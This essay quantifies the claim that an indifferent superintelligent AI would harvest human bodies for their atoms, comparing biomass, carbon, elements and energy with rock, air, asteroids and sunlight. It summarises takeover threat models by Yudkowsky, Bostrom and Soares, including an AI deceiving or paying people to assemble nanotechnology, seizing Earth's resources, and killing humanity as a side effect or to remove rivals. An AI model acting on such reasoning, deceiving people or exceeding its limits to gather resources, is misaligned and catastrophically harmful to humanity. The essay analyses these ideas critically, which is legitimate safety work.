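# How valuable living matter and human bodies would be as raw material to an optimizing AI

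## The claim that people are made of atoms an AI could use

The writers who have worried longest about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a machine far more capable than people would turn the matter and energy around it to some goal unrelated to people, and kill them in the process. This account doesn't involve hatred or revolt, the usual motives in films. Its best-known short form is that people are made of atoms the machine can use for something else. Read literally, this is a claim about raw materials, and we can test it against measurements of the mass of living things, the energy in them, and the rock, sea water and sunlight that a machine could use instead.

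### The sentence and its setting

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made this claim in his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". People usually repeat the slightly older wording from his August 2006 draft, in which the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you" (Yudkowsky, 2006). The journalist Tom Chivers echoed that version in the title of his book on the rationalist movement, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019).

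Early in the chapter, Yudkowsky criticizes anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human. He cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said they believed in a God who could be in many places and attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about him, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer, "Uncomp", and made the same mistake to a lesser extent. Yudkowsky concludes that people who say an AI is unlike a human will still picture one that behaves like a human. In the line about atoms, he rules out two of the human traits in that picture, hatred and affection.

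The line itself comes much later, in a passage about what an AI could do with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky describes one way an AI might get this technology. It works out how proteins fold, e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and gets somebody to mix the resulting vials, through payment or deception. The mixture forms a crude protein machine that builds better ones. He guesses that this would take about a week and admits that he made the scenario up. An AI with this technology could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. This would kill everyone unless the AI took the effect on living things into account when choosing how to rearrange it.

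Yudkowsky's line was meant only to give a reason for killing that requires no feeling. He attaches no mass or price to the atoms. He didn't need to, because he assumed an AI that already reworks whole planets and so takes bodies along with everything else. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. If the AI lacks machinery that can easily reach all matter, then what bodies are worth has to be weighed against the effort of collecting them.

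### Harvest, competition and indifference

Readers can take at least three different claims from the sentence. The harvest claim is that the matter or stored energy in human bodies is worth the effort of collecting it. The competition claim is that living people occupy land and use water, food, electricity and sunlight, all of which have other uses, so an AI that takes these things for itself kills people even if it never touches their bodies. The indifference claim, which is the broadest, is that an AI needs no hostility to do harm, since any large undertaking that takes no account of people can destroy what they need to live.

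The harvest claim is about quantities, and it could be false even if the indifference claim were true. A road crew kills the worms under the roadbed without having a grudge against them or any use for them, and an AI could kill people in the same way even if their bodies were worthless as material. But the harvest claim predicts deaths only if the AI is also indifferent, because an AI whose goal gave enough weight to people's lives would leave them alone however valuable their bodies were.

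The competition claim also depends on quantities, but different ones: how much land and sunlight an expanding AI would take, how much heat it would release, and how fast. It also means that an AI would give up far more by sparing people. An AI that wanted their bodies would give up some tens of kilograms of matter per person, while one that wanted what people live on would give up part or all of their habitat (the land, light, temperature, air, water and food supply that they need). Showing that bodies are nearly worthless as feedstock (material that a production process turns into something else) could therefore leave the case for danger almost unchanged.

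### Why more matter serves almost any goal

The argument concerns an optimizer, a system that picks the actions that best advance its goal, whatever that goal is. An optimizer need not be conscious or have feelings; Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimization process. *The ground of optimization* describes optimization in physical terms, as a system's movement toward the same target region from many starting points, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on its slopes.

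The strength of a system's optimization can be measured in bits as log₂(*V*/*v*). Here *V* is the size of the space of states the world could have ended up in, and *v* is the size of the part that ranks at least as high, by the system's goal, as the state the system brought about. A system that exerts 20 bits hits a target that chance would hit about once in a million tries. The measure works with any ranking, so a system that ranks states by the number of paperclips in them can score as high as one that ranks them by human welfare.

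An indifferent AI is an optimizer whose goal gives no weight, for or against, to whether people live. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the 2008 volume. In the version retold in *the misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, a system tasked with raising a paperclip factory's output becomes able to improve itself for that purpose, then turns the Earth and growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately silly, to help the reader separate ability from purpose. Bostrom holds that the two are largely independent, a view he calls the orthogonality thesis.

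He adds the thesis of instrumental convergence, that certain intermediate aims, including acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. A paperclip maximizer could use more metal to make paperclips, more energy to run factories, and more computers to plan them better. An AI built to prove theorems would have less need for metal to make products, but it would still need matter for computers and energy to run them. Since neither AI's goal includes people's survival, neither has a reason to stop at the edge of a city unless stopping would take fewer resources than continuing.

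The argument that an AI would seek more resources is strongest for goals with no upper limit. An AI that had to make exactly a thousand paperclips could do so with a small workshop, and a second planet would only make it slightly more certain of success or give it some protection against interference. *The problem* (2025), published by Yudkowsky's institute under its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the broader claim that most of the states of the world a superintelligence might try to produce would be incompatible with human life. That seems plausible for states in general, since people can survive only in a narrow range of temperatures and atmospheres. It is less clear how much the claim tells us about the goals of an actual AI, because developers do not draw those goals at random from all possible ones.

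### The claim after 2008

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that human beings might be threats to such an AI and were certainly physical resources. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists as one premise that the AI could bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. Control covers the use of people's labour as well as the harvesting of their bodies. When Bostrom describes how people might die, he emphasizes competition for habitat. In a passage reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise, the AI covers the Earth's surface, perhaps within days or weeks, with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centres and rocket launchers, and people die because their habitat is gone. The AI also takes some bodies apart in that passage, but it does so to scan the brains for any information relevant to its goals, not to obtain raw material.

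The plainest defence of the harvest claim comes from Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) quotes the line about atoms and applies it to the whole biosphere, which he treats mainly as fuel. He answers the objection that the Sun and the asteroids offer vastly more by saying that an indifferent AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere. The only test, then, is whether living matter holds more energy than it takes to extract, and he thinks it does.

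Soares also argues that people would make poor trading partners, because a capable enough AI could rearrange their atoms into something that served it better. This gives weaker support than it seems to for the claim that an AI would harvest people, because an AI able to build such a thing could presumably build it out of rock and air instead. If the argument succeeds, it shows that an indifferent AI would have no use for people as they are. Soares regards the conclusion as overdetermined, since an AI might also kill people to stop them from building another superintelligence, a motive that would not depend on the value of their atoms.

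Yudkowsky and Soares answer further questions from readers on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One answer, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says the most likely outcome is an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end" and wipes out humanity in the process. This claim covers everything on the planet, including soil, water and human bodies, so it would lose almost nothing if bodies turned out to be poor material. *Its Favorite Things*, the web page for the book's fifth chapter, bases the case on two further points, that people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. The point about efficiency concerns whether an AI would keep people alive, and doesn't estimate how valuable their matter would be.

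80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, includes the old chapter in the reading list for its video about the 2025 book.

### A complaint from people who share the worry

Some people who fear AI wish others would stop using the claim about atoms. They point out that most atoms are far easier to get than the ones in people, who run away, hide or fight back. An AI might well kill everybody by taking over the things that keep them fed, or kill them on purpose to remove a threat, and use their bodies only afterwards, if at all. They also worry that a listener is likely to check this claim and, if he finds it absurd, will reject the rest of the argument, even though the rest doesn't depend on it. Others find the image needlessly extreme, because a paperclip maximizer with an ordinary factory and no superhuman technology could make people suffer just by taking the metal and electricity they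 now use for other things to make more paperclips.

The usual reply is that ease of access doesn't matter, because any atom that does not yet serve the AI's goal could serve it, so the AI will eventually use them all. This shows that an AI would eventually use human bodies, provided that collecting them takes fewer resources than they yield, but it doesn't show that this is how people would die. If the AI takes the farmland in its first year and the bodies in its hundredth, people will already have died of hunger.

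The claim could be literally true if self-copying machines converted the surface of the Earth within hours. Fields, power stations and bodies would then all be consumed at once, and it would hardly matter which the AI valued most. At least one critic softened their objection for this reason, while still thinking an AI would be more likely to kill people because they posed a threat, or by using up what they live on. This logic seems about right, but how likely such a fast conversion is remains a separate question, on which people who agree about nearly everything else here disagree.

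Commenters on Soares's post also raised the issue of candour. One compared the prediction that AI will almost certainly kill everyone to a climate activist telling people that a missed emissions target will soon kill all humans, and argued that nobody should make such a claim if it is false, however good the cause. Another, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, asked for numbers and guessed that killing people would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources.

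### What a test would have to measure

The value of living matter as raw material depends on how much of it there is, its energy content, the resources needed to collect it and the value of the alternatives. Suppose a tonne of some material yields a benefit *b* to the AI, and finding, fetching and processing it uses up *c*, measured in the same unit, such as joules. The net return on a stock of *M* tonnes is then *M*(*b* − *c*). Soares's test is only whether *b* exceeds *c*, which is the right test for an AI with all the machines and time it could use.

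A young AI would have few machines, and a machine working on one material cannot work on another at the same time. If a tonne takes *t* hours of machine time, the AI should start with the material that has the highest (*b* − *c*)/*t*. In an invented example, a material that yields 10 units per hour of work and uses up 1 passes Soares's test comfortably, but the AI will still go to a quarry first if the same hour there nets 50. An indifferent AI would therefore harvest living matter at some point if *b* − *c* is positive, but it would do so early, while the people in question were still alive, only if living matter compared well enough with other materials.

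The amount *M* depends on what one counts, since human bodies are only a small part of all living matter, and forests are easier to collect than people. Energy content is the heat a body or a tree releases when it burns, minus the energy needed to evaporate its water. The effort of collection is the hardest of the four to estimate, because people live scattered over every continent and resist capture, and the resources needed to overcome them depend on technology that nobody has built. The alternatives are easier to measure and very large. Yudkowsky estimates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI that had enclosed the Sun in solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth's share of the light by giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy supply, and he expects it to refuse.

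## How much matter living things hold compared with rock, sea, air and asteroids

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), the standard source, combines hundreds of earlier studies and estimates that living things contain about 550 gigatonnes of carbon (Gt C, a gigatonne being a billion tonnes). The estimate is in carbon instead of whole weight because organisms differ so much in how much water they contain. A jellyfish, for example, is about 95 per cent water, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet*. Dry weight is roughly twice the weight of the carbon, so all life on Earth would weigh about 1,100 billion tonnes with the water removed.

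### The census of living matter

Bar-On and colleagues estimated the biosphere's biomass (the matter in living organisms) from local samples, since nobody can weigh it directly. For each group of organisms, they looked for a link between biomass and something scientists have mapped for the whole planet, such as temperature or ocean depth, then used that link to estimate biomass in places nobody had sampled. To estimate the biomass of microbes in the sea, for instance, they averaged the number of cells per litre in each layer of depth, multiplied by the volume of water in that layer, and multiplied again by the carbon in a typical cell. Where several independent methods gave different answers, they usually took the geometric mean, which keeps one very high estimate from dominating the result.

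Plants hold about 450 of the 550 gigatonnes of carbon (Gt C) in living things, and around 70 per cent of that is in stems and tree trunks. Bacteria hold 70 Gt C, fungi 12, the bacteria-like archaea 7, protists (mostly single-celled organisms such as amoebas) 4 and animals 2. Humans hold about 0.06 Gt C, or one part in 9,000 of the total. Termites hold nearly as much, as does a single species of Antarctic krill, and livestock hold more, at 0.1 Gt C. An AI that wanted carbon from living things would therefore mainly seek timber.

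The figure for humans is easy to check because it comes from multiplying the population by an average weight of 50 kg, children included. A later study, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025), gives a combined live weight of about 1,100 million tonnes for humans and domesticated mammals. The Daily Maverick (2025), a South African newspaper, reports the study's figure for humans alone as 420 million tonnes, up from about 50 million in 1850. At the carbon content implied by the census, about 16 per cent of live weight, that is 0.07 Gt C, which hardly changes the result. Packed together, all human bodies would fill a cube about 750 metres on each side.

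Estimates for microbes are much less certain. Bar-On and colleagues think their figure for plants is right to within a factor of 1.2, but they allow a factor of 10 for bacteria and 13 for archaea. For life as a whole they allow a factor of 1.7, which gives a range of about 320 to 940 Gt C. Most of the uncertainty comes from deep underground, where they place about 90 per cent of bacterial biomass. Researchers there mostly sample groundwater, but many of the cells are attached to rock. *A glimpse of the paleome in endolithic microbial communities* notes that scientists have assumed anything from 1 to 10,000 attached cells for each free-floating one.

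Magnabosco and colleagues (2018), in *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface*, used a new compilation of cell counts to estimate that all bacteria and archaea together hold 23 to 31 Gt C, much less than the roughly 77 Gt C in the census of the same year. Deep microbes account for 15 to 23 Gt C of this, according to a news report on the same research, *Life in deep Earth totals 15 to 23 billion tons of carbon* (2018). Putting the lower estimate into the census would cut the total for all life to about 500 Gt C. The question remains open, and a more recent paper, *A global deep terrestrial biosphere core microbiome*, still repeats the older view that the deep subsurface holds 10 to 20 per cent of the Earth's biomass. Milo and co-authors have since published new figures for the ocean and for wild mammals, but the Encyclopedia of the Environment still uses the 2018 census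 as its reference.

The dispute matters little here because a machine could reach the deep microbes only by crushing or flushing huge volumes of rock, and the rock would usually be worth more than the microbes.

### Carbon in air, soil, sea and rock

The air contains more carbon than all living things. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) puts the concentration of carbon dioxide in 2025 at 425.6 parts per million. Each part per million corresponds to 2.124 Gt C, so the total is 904 Gt C. The paper also estimates that people released 10.3 Gt C from fossil fuels and cement in 2024. At that rate, these sources put as much carbon into the air in about two days as all human bodies contain.

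Soils and sea water hold even more. A diagram from the 2023 edition of the same budget, *The global carbon cycle*, gives 1,700 Gt C for ordinary soils, 1,400 for permafrost and 37,000 for inorganic carbon dissolved in the ocean. It puts fossil fuel reserves, the deposits that companies could profitably extract today, at 560 Gt C in coal, 230 in oil and 115 in gas. These add up to 905, almost exactly the amount in the air. Resources, which also include deposits too poor or too difficult to exploit at present, are about twenty times larger. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, lists 11,490 Gt C of coal, 6,780 of oil and 365 of gas in its *Global carbon (CO2) budget (2010–2019)*.

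All of these are small beside the carbon in rock. Lee, Jiang and colleagues, in *A Framework for Understanding Whole-Earth Carbon Cycling*, cite an estimate of 34 million Gt C for the sedimentary rocks of the continents. Geologists usually assume that about a fifth of this is organic carbon, the remains of dead organisms, and that the rest, about 27 million Gt C, is in carbonates such as limestone. Estimates for the whole continental crust range from 42 million to 260 million Gt C, a difference of about 400,000 times the carbon in all living things. They differ mainly because the carbon content of igneous and metamorphic rocks varies greatly from place to place.

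In *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018) estimate the mass of the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, at 4.008 × 10⁻⁴ Earth masses, or about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg. They calculated it from the belt's gravitational pull on the planets, by fitting a model of the solar system to more than 800,000 observations of planets and spacecraft.

Only part of the belt is rich in carbon. DeMeo and Carry (2013), in *The taxonomic distribution of asteroids from multi-filter all-sky photometric surveys*, sorted asteroids into classes and estimated the mass of each. They found that the dark C class, which astronomers link to carbon-rich meteorites, has six times the mass of the stony S class. If one leaves out Ceres and Hygiea, two large C-class bodies that together make up about 38 per cent of the belt, the ratio falls to two. So 38 per cent of the belt must equal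 four times the mass of the S class. The S class is then 9.5 per cent of the belt and the C class about 57 per cent. Since the ratios are rounded, it is safer to say half. Meteorites from the commonest carbon-rich group are about 2 per cent carbon, so the C class holds roughly

2.4 × 10²¹ kg × 0.5 × 0.02 = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ kg, or 24 million Gt C.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because carbon-rich meteorites contain anywhere from under 1 to about 4 per cent carbon. It is probably too low, since it leaves out other dark classes of asteroid that may also contain carbon.

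| Stock | Carbon (Gt C) | Multiple of all life | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.06 | 0.0001 | Bar-On and colleagues |
| All living things | 550 | 1 | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Atmosphere | 904 | 1.6 | Friedlingstein and colleagues |
| Fossil fuel reserves | 905 | 1.6 | *The global carbon cycle* |
| Soils and permafrost | 3,100 | 5.6 | *The global carbon cycle* |
| Fossil fuel resources | 18,600 | 34 | IPCC |
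| Inorganic carbon dissolved in the ocean | 37,000 | 67 | *The global carbon cycle* |
| C-class asteroids | 24 million | 44,000 | computed from Pitjeva and Pitjev and DeMeo and Carry |
| Carbonate rock | 27 million | 49,000 | Lee and colleagues |
| Whole continental crust | 42 to 260 million | 76,000 to 470,000 | Lee and colleagues |

Human bodies contain between one 4-billionth and one 700-millionth as much carbon as the crust. This is close to the billionth that Paul Christiano gave as his upper guess for what an AI would gain by killing people. Soares argues that an AI could take the carbon in both people and the crust, and this comparison doesn't refute him, but an AI that left people alone would give up very little carbon.

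The asteroid belt's C-class bodies hold about as much carbon as the limestone and other carbonates on the continents, so an AI short of carbon would not need to leave the Earth for it. The whole belt has nearly six billion times the mass of all human bodies. The Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune, has almost fifty times the mass of the asteroid belt, according to Pitjeva and Pitjev.

### The elements in a body

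An AI would need elements besides carbon, and what it needed would depend on what it was building. The table below compares textbook values, by weight, for an adult body and average continental rock. The range for carbon in the crust follows from the two estimates above.

| Element | Adult body | Continental crust | Main uses in computers, solar panels and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 65% | 46% | glass |
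| Carbon | 18% | 0.2 to 1.2% | plastics, carbon fibre, a little in steel |
| Hydrogen | 10% | 0.1% | plastics |
| Nitrogen | 3% | under 0.01% | thin coatings on chips and solar cells |
| Calcium | 1.5% | 4% | glass, cement |
| Phosphorus | 1% | 0.1% | some batteries, traces in silicon |
| Iron | 0.006% | 5% | frames, motors, transformers |
| Silicon | 0.001% | 28% | chips, solar cells, glass |
| Aluminium | 0.0001% | 8% | frames, wiring, heat sinks |

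Most of the oxygen and hydrogen in a body is in its water. All human bodies together hold about a quarter of a cubic kilometre of water, which is what the Amazon carries to the sea in about 20 minutes. Calcium is just as easy to obtain. Human bodies contain about 6 million tonnes of it, and cement works worldwide use that much in about two days.

The case for using living things as a source is slightly better for nitrogen. Air is about three-quarters nitrogen by weight, but that nitrogen reacts with very little, whereas the nitrogen in protein is already part of more useful compounds. Even so, the world's ammonia plants convert as much nitrogen from the air in about a month as all human bodies contain.

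The elements at the bottom of the table matter most for the machines people build now. A solar panel is roughly three-quarters glass by weight, with an aluminium frame, some plastic, a few per cent of silicon and a little copper. Computers use silicon for chips, copper for wiring, and steel or aluminium for racks. Bodies contain hardly any silicon, aluminium, iron or copper. Weight for weight, ordinary rock has about 20,000 times as much silicon as a person.

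Bodies would be a better match for an AI that built mostly in carbon and hydrogen, because a kilogram of flesh contains much more of both than a kilogram of granite. Theoretical designs for molecular nanotechnology, the kind of machinery in Yudkowsky's scenario, have often favoured diamond-like carbon. But the air holds about 15,000 times as much carbon as human bodies do, and plants, which could supply an AI that wanted organic carbon, hold 7,500 times as much.

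An AI that wanted refined materials in the forms people use today could use what people have already made. The Encyclopedia of the Environment cites an estimate by Elhacham and colleagues (2020) that the mass of human-made materials overtook the dry mass of all living things in about 2020, give or take six years. Much of the human-made mass is concrete and gravel, but it also includes steel and aluminium that people have already mined, smelted and moved to places with road access.

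### Iron and phosphorus

Iron shows how little bodies would contribute to present-day industry. An adult contains about 4 grams of it, much of it in the blood. For 8.2 billion people this gives

8.2 × 10⁹ × 4 g ≈ 33,000 tonnes.

Steelworks make about 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, nearly all of it iron. That is about 3,600 tonnes a minute, so they would match all the iron in humanity in about nine minutes. This is a slight overestimate, because it counts children as containing as much iron as adults. Rock would be a better source of iron than people, since average rock has nearly 900 times as much iron per kilogram as a human body.

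Of the elements worked out here, phosphorus is the one for which human bodies come closest to being a significant source. About 1 per cent of a body is phosphorus, most of it in the bones and teeth, so 420 million tonnes of people contain about 4.2 million tonnes. Mines produce roughly 240 million tonnes of phosphate rock a year, about 13 per cent of which is phosphorus, or some 31 million tonnes. All the phosphorus in human bodies therefore equals about seven weeks of mining. The equivalent figure for nitrogen, the next highest, is about a month.

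The phosphorus in human bodies could be useful to an AI for making batteries. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are common in electric cars and grid storage, need around 0.4 kg of phosphorus per kilowatt-hour of capacity. Human bodies contain enough for about 10 billion kilowatt-hours, more than the world's battery factories make in a year.

But an AI that killed everyone would still have the phosphate mines, and it could use nearly all their output for its own purposes. Most of that output now goes into fertilizer to grow food for people and their animals, and that food would no longer be needed. If the AI kept the existing mines running, they would supply as much phosphate within about two months as it could get by collecting and processing every body on the planet. If it let people live, it would have to compete with them for phosphate every year. So the competition claim is stronger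 than the harvest claim even for phosphorus, the element that suits the harvest claim best.

### Grade and chemical form

A large stock of an element can still be a poor source if the element is too dilute. Sea water contains thousands of tonnes of gold, but nobody extracts it commercially because each gram is spread through about 100 million tonnes of water. Miners therefore look at grade, the share of a deposit that is the element they want. At a lower grade, they have to dig, move and treat more material for each tonne they keep.

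Living matter compares much better on grade than on quantity. The next table shows how much of each material contains a tonne of carbon. The figure for limestone comes from its formula, CaCO₃, which is 12% carbon by mass. The figure for air is the concentration given by Friedlingstein and colleagues, converted from a share of molecules to a share of mass.

| Material | Carbon by weight | Tonnes containing one tonne of carbon |
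|---|---|---|
| Coal | 60 to 90% | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Dry biomass | about 50% | 2 |
| Human bodies, undried | 16 to 18% | about 6 |
| Limestone | 12% | 8 |
| Carbon-rich meteorite | about 2% | 50 |
| Average continental crust | 0.2 to 1.2% | 80 to 500 |
| Air | 0.018% | 5,700 |
| Sea water | 0.003% | 36,000 |

Dry wood is thus a rich source of carbon. The huge multiples in the table of stocks make rock look like a better alternative than it is, because an AI would have to process between 40 and 250 times as much average crust as dry wood to get the same amount of carbon. Air has a far lower concentration of carbon than crust. To collect the roughly 8 kg of carbon in an average person, a machine would have to remove all the carbon dioxide from a cube of air more than 30 metres on each side.

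Human bodies are a much poorer source of carbon than wood, mainly because they contain so much water. An undried body has only about one and a half times as much carbon per tonne as limestone, which lies in beds that can be hundreds of metres thick. Limestone from a single quarry is also nearly uniform, so one process can handle all of it, whereas a body is a mixture of water, fat, protein and bone, and its useful elements have to be separated from one another.

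The human body is about 1 per cent phosphorus, roughly ten times the concentration in average rock but only a thirteenth of that in phosphate ore. Bone mineral is about 18 per cent phosphorus, which makes it richer than the ore, and it is chemically very similar. However, each person contains only a few kilograms of bone mineral, and a processor would have to remove everything else to get it.

Chemical form can matter as much as grade. The carbon in limestone and air is bound to oxygen, so extracting pure carbon from them takes a lot of energy. The carbon in wood, fat and coal is reduced, so it can still burn and release energy. This gives living matter a considerable advantage over limestone, because each tonne can supply some of the energy needed to process it.

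Being chemically reduced gives living matter no advantage over coal, which is also reduced and has a higher carbon content than dry wood. By the IPCC's figure, coal resources hold about 21 times as much carbon as all living things. Sedimentary rock holds far more organic carbon, around 7 million Gt C, or 12,000 times the living total, but most of it is spread thinly through shale. An AI choosing by carbon content and chemical form alone would start with coal and oil, then move on to forests. It would reach people later, and they would add about one part in 7,500 to what it had already taken from plants.

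## How much energy living things hold compared with sunlight and other fuels

Soares treats living things mainly as fuel. All of them together hold only about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a day and a half, and human bodies hold about 22 seconds' worth of sunlight.

### Why living matter burns

A plant uses the energy in sunlight to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar and oxygen:

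CO₂ + H₂O + light → CH₂O + O₂

Here CH₂O stands for a sixth of a glucose molecule. Burning the sugar, or the wood or fat an organism has made from it, reverses the reaction and releases the energy as heat. Digestion also reverses it, in many small steps, and releases the same total energy.

Burning 180 grams of glucose, which contain 72 grams of carbon, releases about 2.8 megajoules (MJ, a million joules). That works out at 39 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Dry wood gives nearly the same result, since it releases about 20 MJ per kilogram and is half carbon. Most of the biosphere is plant tissue, so this figure will do for all 550 Gt C of it:

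5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 39 MJ/kg ≈ 2.1 × 10²² J

This is 21 zettajoules (ZJ, 10²¹ joules).

*The Sunlight Budget of Earth* (Clamons, 2025) gives incoming sunlight as 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole globe, day and night. The Earth's surface measures 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the planet intercepts about 1.73 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 15 ZJ a day. At that rate, 21 ZJ takes about 34 hours to arrive. Clamons also gives a total for the Earth of 122 million gigawatts, which is lower than his average implies. At that lower rate, 21 ZJ would take two days.

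The uncertainty in the census matters more, because its range of 320 to 940 Gt C gives anything from 20 to 59 hours of sunlight. Even the middle figure overstates the value of living matter as fuel, because it includes microbes deep underground that nobody could collect and burn at a profit. It also assumes dry fuel, but fresh wood is about half water, and evaporating that water and the water formed during burning takes nearly a fifth of the heat.

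Forests that took centuries to grow hold so little energy partly because plants capture very little light. Clamons estimates that all photosynthesis, wild and farmed, uses about 0.5 per cent of the sunlight absorbed at the Earth's surface, and plants then burn much of what they capture to stay alive. They usually run short of water, nitrogen or phosphorus before they run short of sunlight. Dead plants also rot, burn or get eaten, so the stock doesn't keep building up.

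### The biosphere as a battery

Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015) use the same method in *Human domination of the biosphere*, but with 35 MJ per kilogram of carbon instead of 39, and get almost the same total, 19.2 ZJ. They describe the Earth as a battery that photosynthesis has charged very slowly and people are now discharging quickly. New plant growth adds about 2 ZJ a year, so the living stock equals roughly ten years of growth.

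By one estimate, living things held about 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon two thousand years ago, storing 35 zettajoules (ZJ) of energy, and people have since removed about 45 per cent of it, mostly by clearing forests. That loss of about 16 ZJ transformed most of the planet's habitable land, but the Sun delivers as much energy to Earth in about 25 hours.

Schramski and colleagues also divide the energy in plants by the energy in the food humanity eats in a year. The result for 2000 was 1,029 years, down from 67,000 at the start of the period. The calculation counts all plant matter as food, even tree trunks. Schramski acknowledges this in the University of Georgia's *Earth's battery running low*, where he says the measure is meant to show the trend, not to predict how much food is left.

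The battery comparison shows how much energy living things store, but it is misleading about how valuable that energy would be to an AI. The paper argues that nothing can replace living biomass. That is true for people, who have to eat, and for the ecosystems that keep the planet habitable, but a machine that runs on electricity has many substitutes. The paper also calls sunlight low-quality energy. Sunlight is spread thin, but its quality is high, because a device could in principle turn more than 90 per cent of it into useful work. Ordinary solar panels already manage about 20 per cent. A power station that burns wood rarely turns more than 40 per cent of the wood's energy into electricity, and the tree stored less than 1 per cent of the light that fell on it.

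Multiplying the carbon stocks given earlier by the heat each kind of carbon releases gives the energy in Earth's other fuels, for comparison with living matter. Coal releases about 39 MJ per kilogram of carbon, oil about 50 and gas about 65, because oil and gas contain more hydrogen, which also burns. By this method, fossil fuel reserves hold 41 ZJ, close to the limit of 40 ZJ that Schramski and colleagues set for recoverable fossil fuels. The nuclear fuel figure also comes from their paper. The soil figure assumes that dead plant matter releases as much heat per kilogram of carbon as living matter does.

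| Store of energy | Energy (ZJ) | Time for the Earth to intercept as much sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.004 | 22 seconds |
| All living things | 21 | 34 hours |
| Fossil fuel reserves | 41 | 2.7 days |
| Dead plant matter in soils and permafrost | 120 | 8 days |
| Recoverable nuclear fuel | 500 | 33 days |
| Fossil fuel resources | 810 | 54 days |

Much of the fuel in the last row would take more energy to dig up than it returned. But even if an AI could use only a twentieth of the row's total, that would be about twice the energy in all living things on Earth.

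All of these stores are tiny compared with the Sun's output, most of which misses the Earth. The Sun takes about 56 millionths of a second to give off as much energy as the whole biosphere holds.

### Soares's square metre

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight over the same area. He warns that he hasn't done the calculation for years, though it is easy to redo.

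Plants hold 450 Gt of carbon, nearly all of it on land, and land covers 149 million square kilometres. An average square metre of land carries about 3 kg of carbon in plants, which would release 118 MJ if burned. Clamons says the atmosphere absorbs or reflects roughly half of all sunlight, so about 170 watts per square metre reach the ground, or 15 MJ a day. The plants on a square metre of land therefore hold about eight times the energy that sunlight delivers to it in a day, which is close to the ratio Soares remembered.

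His figure is about three and a half times too high for the Earth as a whole. Spread over land and sea together, the 21 ZJ in living things comes to 42 MJ per square metre, just under three days of sunlight at the ground. The average is low because marine life amounts to only about 6 Gt C, and burning everything under a square metre of ocean would yield about as much energy as an hour of the sunlight falling on it. A dense tropical forest, by contrast, can hold 15 kg of carbon per square metre, with energy equal to about 40 days of sunlight.

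The tenfold figure is therefore fair for land, but it compares burning the plants, which an AI can do only once, with collecting sunlight, which it can do every day. If the AI burned the plants from an average square metre of land in a power station that turns 40 per cent of the heat into electricity, it would get 47 MJ. A solar panel of 20 per cent efficiency on the same spot produces about 3 MJ a day and would pass that total in 16 days. In the tropical forest this would take less than three months, and the panel would keep working for decades.

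Soares's argument is strongest on the point that an AI would have to build the panels first. Clamons estimates that all the world's solar panels generate an average of about 240 gigawatts of electricity. At that rate, they would take about 1,100 years to generate as much electricity as the whole biosphere could yield as fuel in power stations, so forests would be a very large energy store for an AI limited to today's panels.

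Burning the forests would also take machines. People used 0.53 ZJ of energy of all kinds in 2013, according to Schramski and colleagues. At that rate, an AI would need about 40 years to burn all living matter. To finish in one year, it would need about 40 times the world's present capacity to dig, ship and burn fuel. It would have to weigh the effort of building that capacity against the effort of building solar panels.

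Timber passes Soares's test of holding more energy than it takes to extract, since felling and hauling wood normally uses only a few per cent of the energy in it. In his reply to Soares, Christiano grants that an AI could develop slightly faster by burning the biosphere, but calls the gain a "rounding error" compared with the time it would lose by keeping the Earth livable.

### The energy in a human body

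The best figures for the energy in human bodies come from archaeology. Cole (2017) calculated them in *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* to learn whether prehistoric people ate each other for the calories. He combined chemical analyses of four male bodies, published in the 1940s and 1950s, and found that an average man of 66 kg contained 143,771 kilocalories, or about 600 MJ, as much as 17 litres of diesel.

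Fat tissue makes up 8.7 kg of this man but holds 35 per cent of the energy. His muscles weigh nearly three times as much and hold 23 per cent. Most of the rest is in his skeleton, skin and organs. A thinner person would therefore hold much less energy per kilogram.

Cole counts food energy, which differs slightly from the heat released by burning. Burning releases some energy from protein that digestion leaves behind, which would raise the total to about 700 MJ. But evaporating the body's roughly 40 litres of water would take about 100 MJ. The two corrections roughly cancel, so 600 MJ, or 9.1 MJ per kilogram, is a reasonable estimate of what a furnace could get.

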